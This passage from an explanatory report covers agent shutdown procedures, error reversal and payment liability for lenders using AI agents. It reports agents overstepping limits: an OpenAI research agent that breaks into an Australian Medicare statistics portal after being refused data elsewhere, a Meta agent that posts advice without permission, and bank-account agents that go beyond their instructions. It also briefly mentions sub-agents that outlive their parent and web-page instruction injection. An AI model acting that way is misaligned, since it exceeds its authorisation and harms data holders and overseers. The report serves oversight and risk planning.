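3. Cancel queued payments, automatic retries and scheduled jobs, including the nightly revision.
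4. Stop any sub-agents, which are agents that the first one has started to do part of its work. They may have their own logins and carry on after it stops, so the lender needs a list of them that the agent doesn't keep.
5. Copy the logs and the agent's memory before anyone restarts or changes it.
6. Pass open cases to clerks.

Any clerk should be able to stop the agent without asking a manager, since a needless stop usually delays work by no more than a few hours. Only a manager should be able to restart it, once the cause of the stop is known and the agent has been tested. The lender also has to check cases that the stop interrupted, because the agent may have sent a payment without recording it and would then send it again.

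Falling back to manual work is the hardest step if the lender has reduced its staff. On 20 working days a month, 10,000 requests come to 500 a day. At three minutes each, that is 25 hours of work, enough to occupy just over four clerks for six hours each. If only one clerk is available, 380 requests a day go unanswered, and the backlog reaches 1,900 after a five-day week. The lender can handle requests from people in payment difficulties first, but it should also decide in advance which other staff will help. European supervisors were already asking banks about controlled shutdowns in October 2026, and a lender would be able to answer them better with results from timed drills held twice a year than with a written plan.

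Stopping some agents doesn't end the loss. When Knight Capital stopped sending orders, it still owned about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold short (sold without owning them) about $3.15 billion more, and it had to get out of both positions. A firm with a trading agent needs people who can close such positions by hand.

### What the lender can undo

A mistaken entry in a bank's own books is the easiest kind of error to reverse. In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280, according to The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025). An employee using a rarely needed backup screen didn't delete the 15 zeros already in the amount field, and a second official who checked the transaction missed the error. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's balances 90 minutes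 after the payment posted. The bank reversed the payment several hours later, and no money left Citi.

A few years earlier, Citi had mistakenly sent $900 million to creditors of the cosmetics company Revlon. That money did leave the bank, and Citi had to go to court because some of the creditors refused to return it. The size of an error therefore matters less than where the money has gone. Holding refunds in an internal account for an hour before release would give a lender time to reverse some mistakes, with little inconvenience to customers.

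The lender can't take back a message or a record that someone has already read. It can restore a deleted file if it has a backup the agent couldn't reach. It can remove a fraud marker from its own system, but must also tell every organisation that received the marker.

Restoring an earlier version of the agent, as described in the procedure for self-changes, repairs none of this. The lender still has to find everyone the faulty version affected. If the log records the version and the rule behind each decision, one search can list these people. Without those entries, clerks would have to reread every case from the period. In the faulty-instruction example, the agent makes about 373 wrong refunds in a week. Customers who received too little should get the rest without having to complain. Demanding €30 back from those who received too much may not be worth the clerks' time and the lost goodwill,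 so the lender might reasonably absorb that loss.

### The Medicare portal

Two incidents in 2026 show how access to data can go wrong, and how long it can take to find out. In the first, OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried to get non-public data from one Australian government body and failed. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages tabled in parliament:

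| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, see the email almost 36 hours later |
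| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its portal |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident and another 29 to report it. The company found it only by reviewing billions of past runs, a search it began after the Hugging Face attack. The records evidently contained enough to identify the breach, but nobody was alerted when it happened. OpenAI attributed the reporting delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

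Systems on the Australian side also failed to detect the breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). An alarm that flagged attempts to try a new route after a refusal might have caught the breach on either side.

The harm seems to have been limited. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. This claim relies on the company's own review, but it is more credible because the portal was for aggregate statistics. OpenAI says the material the agent accessed included aggregate health statistics, internal file names and parts of the portal's program files and settings. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

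### Advice at Meta, and agents in bank accounts

At Meta, an employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague used an AI agent to analyse it. The agent posted an answer without the colleague's permission. When someone acted on the advice, engineers gained access to large amounts of data they weren't authorised to see. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* says the access lasted over two hours and that Meta gave the incident the second-highest severity rating. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) says it lasted almost two hours and quotes a spokesperson as saying that "no user data was mishandled".

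A person made the harmful change, so a checkpoint on the agent's tool calls would have covered only a forum post. Blocking the post would have helped, but the agent could have given its user the same bad advice in private. It is more reliable to check any change that widens access to sensitive data, whoever makes it.

Finance had its own scare in October 2026. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*, drawing on Reuters and Axios, reports that banks found customers' agents working inside accounts. Some agents appeared to attempt things beyond their instructions, and some had contacted customer service centres. There were no confirmed reports of customers losing money, and Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents in its systems. The number of attempts looks small so far. The National Law Review reports that Charles Schwab, a US broker, blocks 10 to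 20 attempts a week by unauthorised agents to move clients' money.

### Telling regulators and customers

Under the GDPR, an organisation must report a personal data breach to its regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. It need not report a breach that is unlikely to put people at risk. If a breach is likely to put people at high risk, it must also tell those people. The UK has kept the same deadline. If an agent's supplier processes data for a lender, it must tell the lender of any breach without undue delay, and the contract should name a person to call. The United States has no single equivalent, and duties vary by state and type of institution.

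A breach includes unauthorised access as well as loss or theft, so exposing data to a company's own staff, as happened at Meta, can count even if no outsider sees it. Whether the company must report the breach depends on the risk to the people concerned.

The law is less clear on when an organisation that relies on agents becomes "aware". If an automated alert sits unread over a weekend, the lender could argue that nobody knew until Monday. A regulator could answer that a lender can't extend the deadline by failing to read its alerts. The regulator's view fits the purpose of the rule better, and a lender would be wise to plan for it. If OpenAI had been under the 72-hour rule and had become aware on 12 August, its deadline would have been 15 August. This comparison only illustrates the timescale, since the agent apparently took no personal data.

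Good logs can also help a company warn people sooner that their data was exposed. Serviceaide's *Notice of Security Incident* (2025) describes how a database of a US healthcare provider's patient information was accidentally made public for about seven weeks in 2024. Serviceaide, an IT support company, learned of this on 15 November but dated its letter to patients 9 May, almost six months later. It spent much of that time finding out whose data the database contained. It found no evidence that anyone had copied the data, but could not rule it out. A lender that records which fields its agent opened, and for which customers, could start writing to those customers the day it learns of a problem.

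### Who pays for an unauthorised payment

When the refund agent pays the wrong person, the lender bears the loss, because it gave the agent the power to pay and its bank will treat the payment as authorised. Who bears a household's loss is harder to determine. Under payment law, that depends on whether the customer consented to the payment, and someone who tells an agent to "deal with my bills" has consented to a goal but not to each transfer.

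In the EU, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. Under the European Banking Authority's *Article 73*, the bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss if someone used a lost or stolen card or login, and all of it if the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. If the loss is the liability of a licensed payment initiation provider, which starts payments from a customer's account at their request, the provider must compensate the bank.

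Most personal agents that log in with a password don't fit this scheme neatly. The bank can argue that the customer was grossly negligent in handing over the password, and the customer can reply that the agent never had consent for that payment. There is no clear rule for deciding between them. The EU's planned Payment Services Regulation would keep the next-day refund and also make banks refund customers deceived by a fraudster posing as their bank. According to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026), the European Parliament planned to vote on the regulation on 14 December 2026, and the main fraud rules would apply from late 2028 at the earliest.

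The UK's rules on unauthorised payments come from the same EU directive and also require a refund by the end of the next business day. Since October 2024, UK banks have also had to reimburse most customers whom fraudsters trick into sending a bank transfer, up to a limit. This reimbursement doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes. It is unclear whether it applies when a fraudster hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them, because the customer may not count as having been deceived under the rules.

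US law caps a consumer's loss from an unauthorised electronic transfer at $50 if they report a lost or stolen means of access within two business days of learning of it, and at $500 if they report it later. Losses can be unlimited if they ignore a bank statement for more than 60 days. Under the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a means of access includes a debit card, a PIN or anything else a consumer can use to start a transfer. But the protection excludes transfers by a person to whom the customer gave that access, until the customer tells the bank that the person is no longer authorised. A customer who gives an agent a password may therefore have no protection even when it does something they never asked for. A court might apply this exclusion even if software isn't a "person", by looking to the company that runs it.

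The rules for wire transfers are also in dispute. In January 2025, a federal court in New York refused to dismiss a claim that consumer protection law covers part of the wire transfer process, although Citibank argued that a different law applies, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Southern District of New York declines to dismiss N.Y. attorney general’s EFTA* (2025).

US banks have tried to settle by contract who is responsible for an agent's actions. JPMorgan Chase's terms from January 2027 make a customer who gives an agent access responsible for everything it does, the National Law Review reports. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* adds that Citi's terms apply even if someone hacks the agent, though not to Citi's own AI tools. Wells Fargo went further in November 2026 by requiring customers to revoke an agent's authority in time, keep proof that they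 did so and show it if the bank asks, according to Realtid's *Bankerna*. A Wells Fargo spokesperson said customers can withdraw an agent's authority outside the bank's systems, where the bank can't always see it.

That explanation is partly reasonable, but these terms apply only as far as the law allows. US law bars banks from using a contract to remove consumers' rights over electronic transfers, and requires the bank to show that a disputed transfer was authorised. A court may therefore reject a demand that the customer prove otherwise. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, raised another open question: who pays if a customer can prove that she told the agent to stop, but it carried on?

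Until courts or regulators answer this question, the customer should not rely on telling the agent that it no longer has permission. She should change her password, end the agent's access in the bank's settings if the bank offers that option, tell the bank the same thing in writing, and keep a copy of the message.
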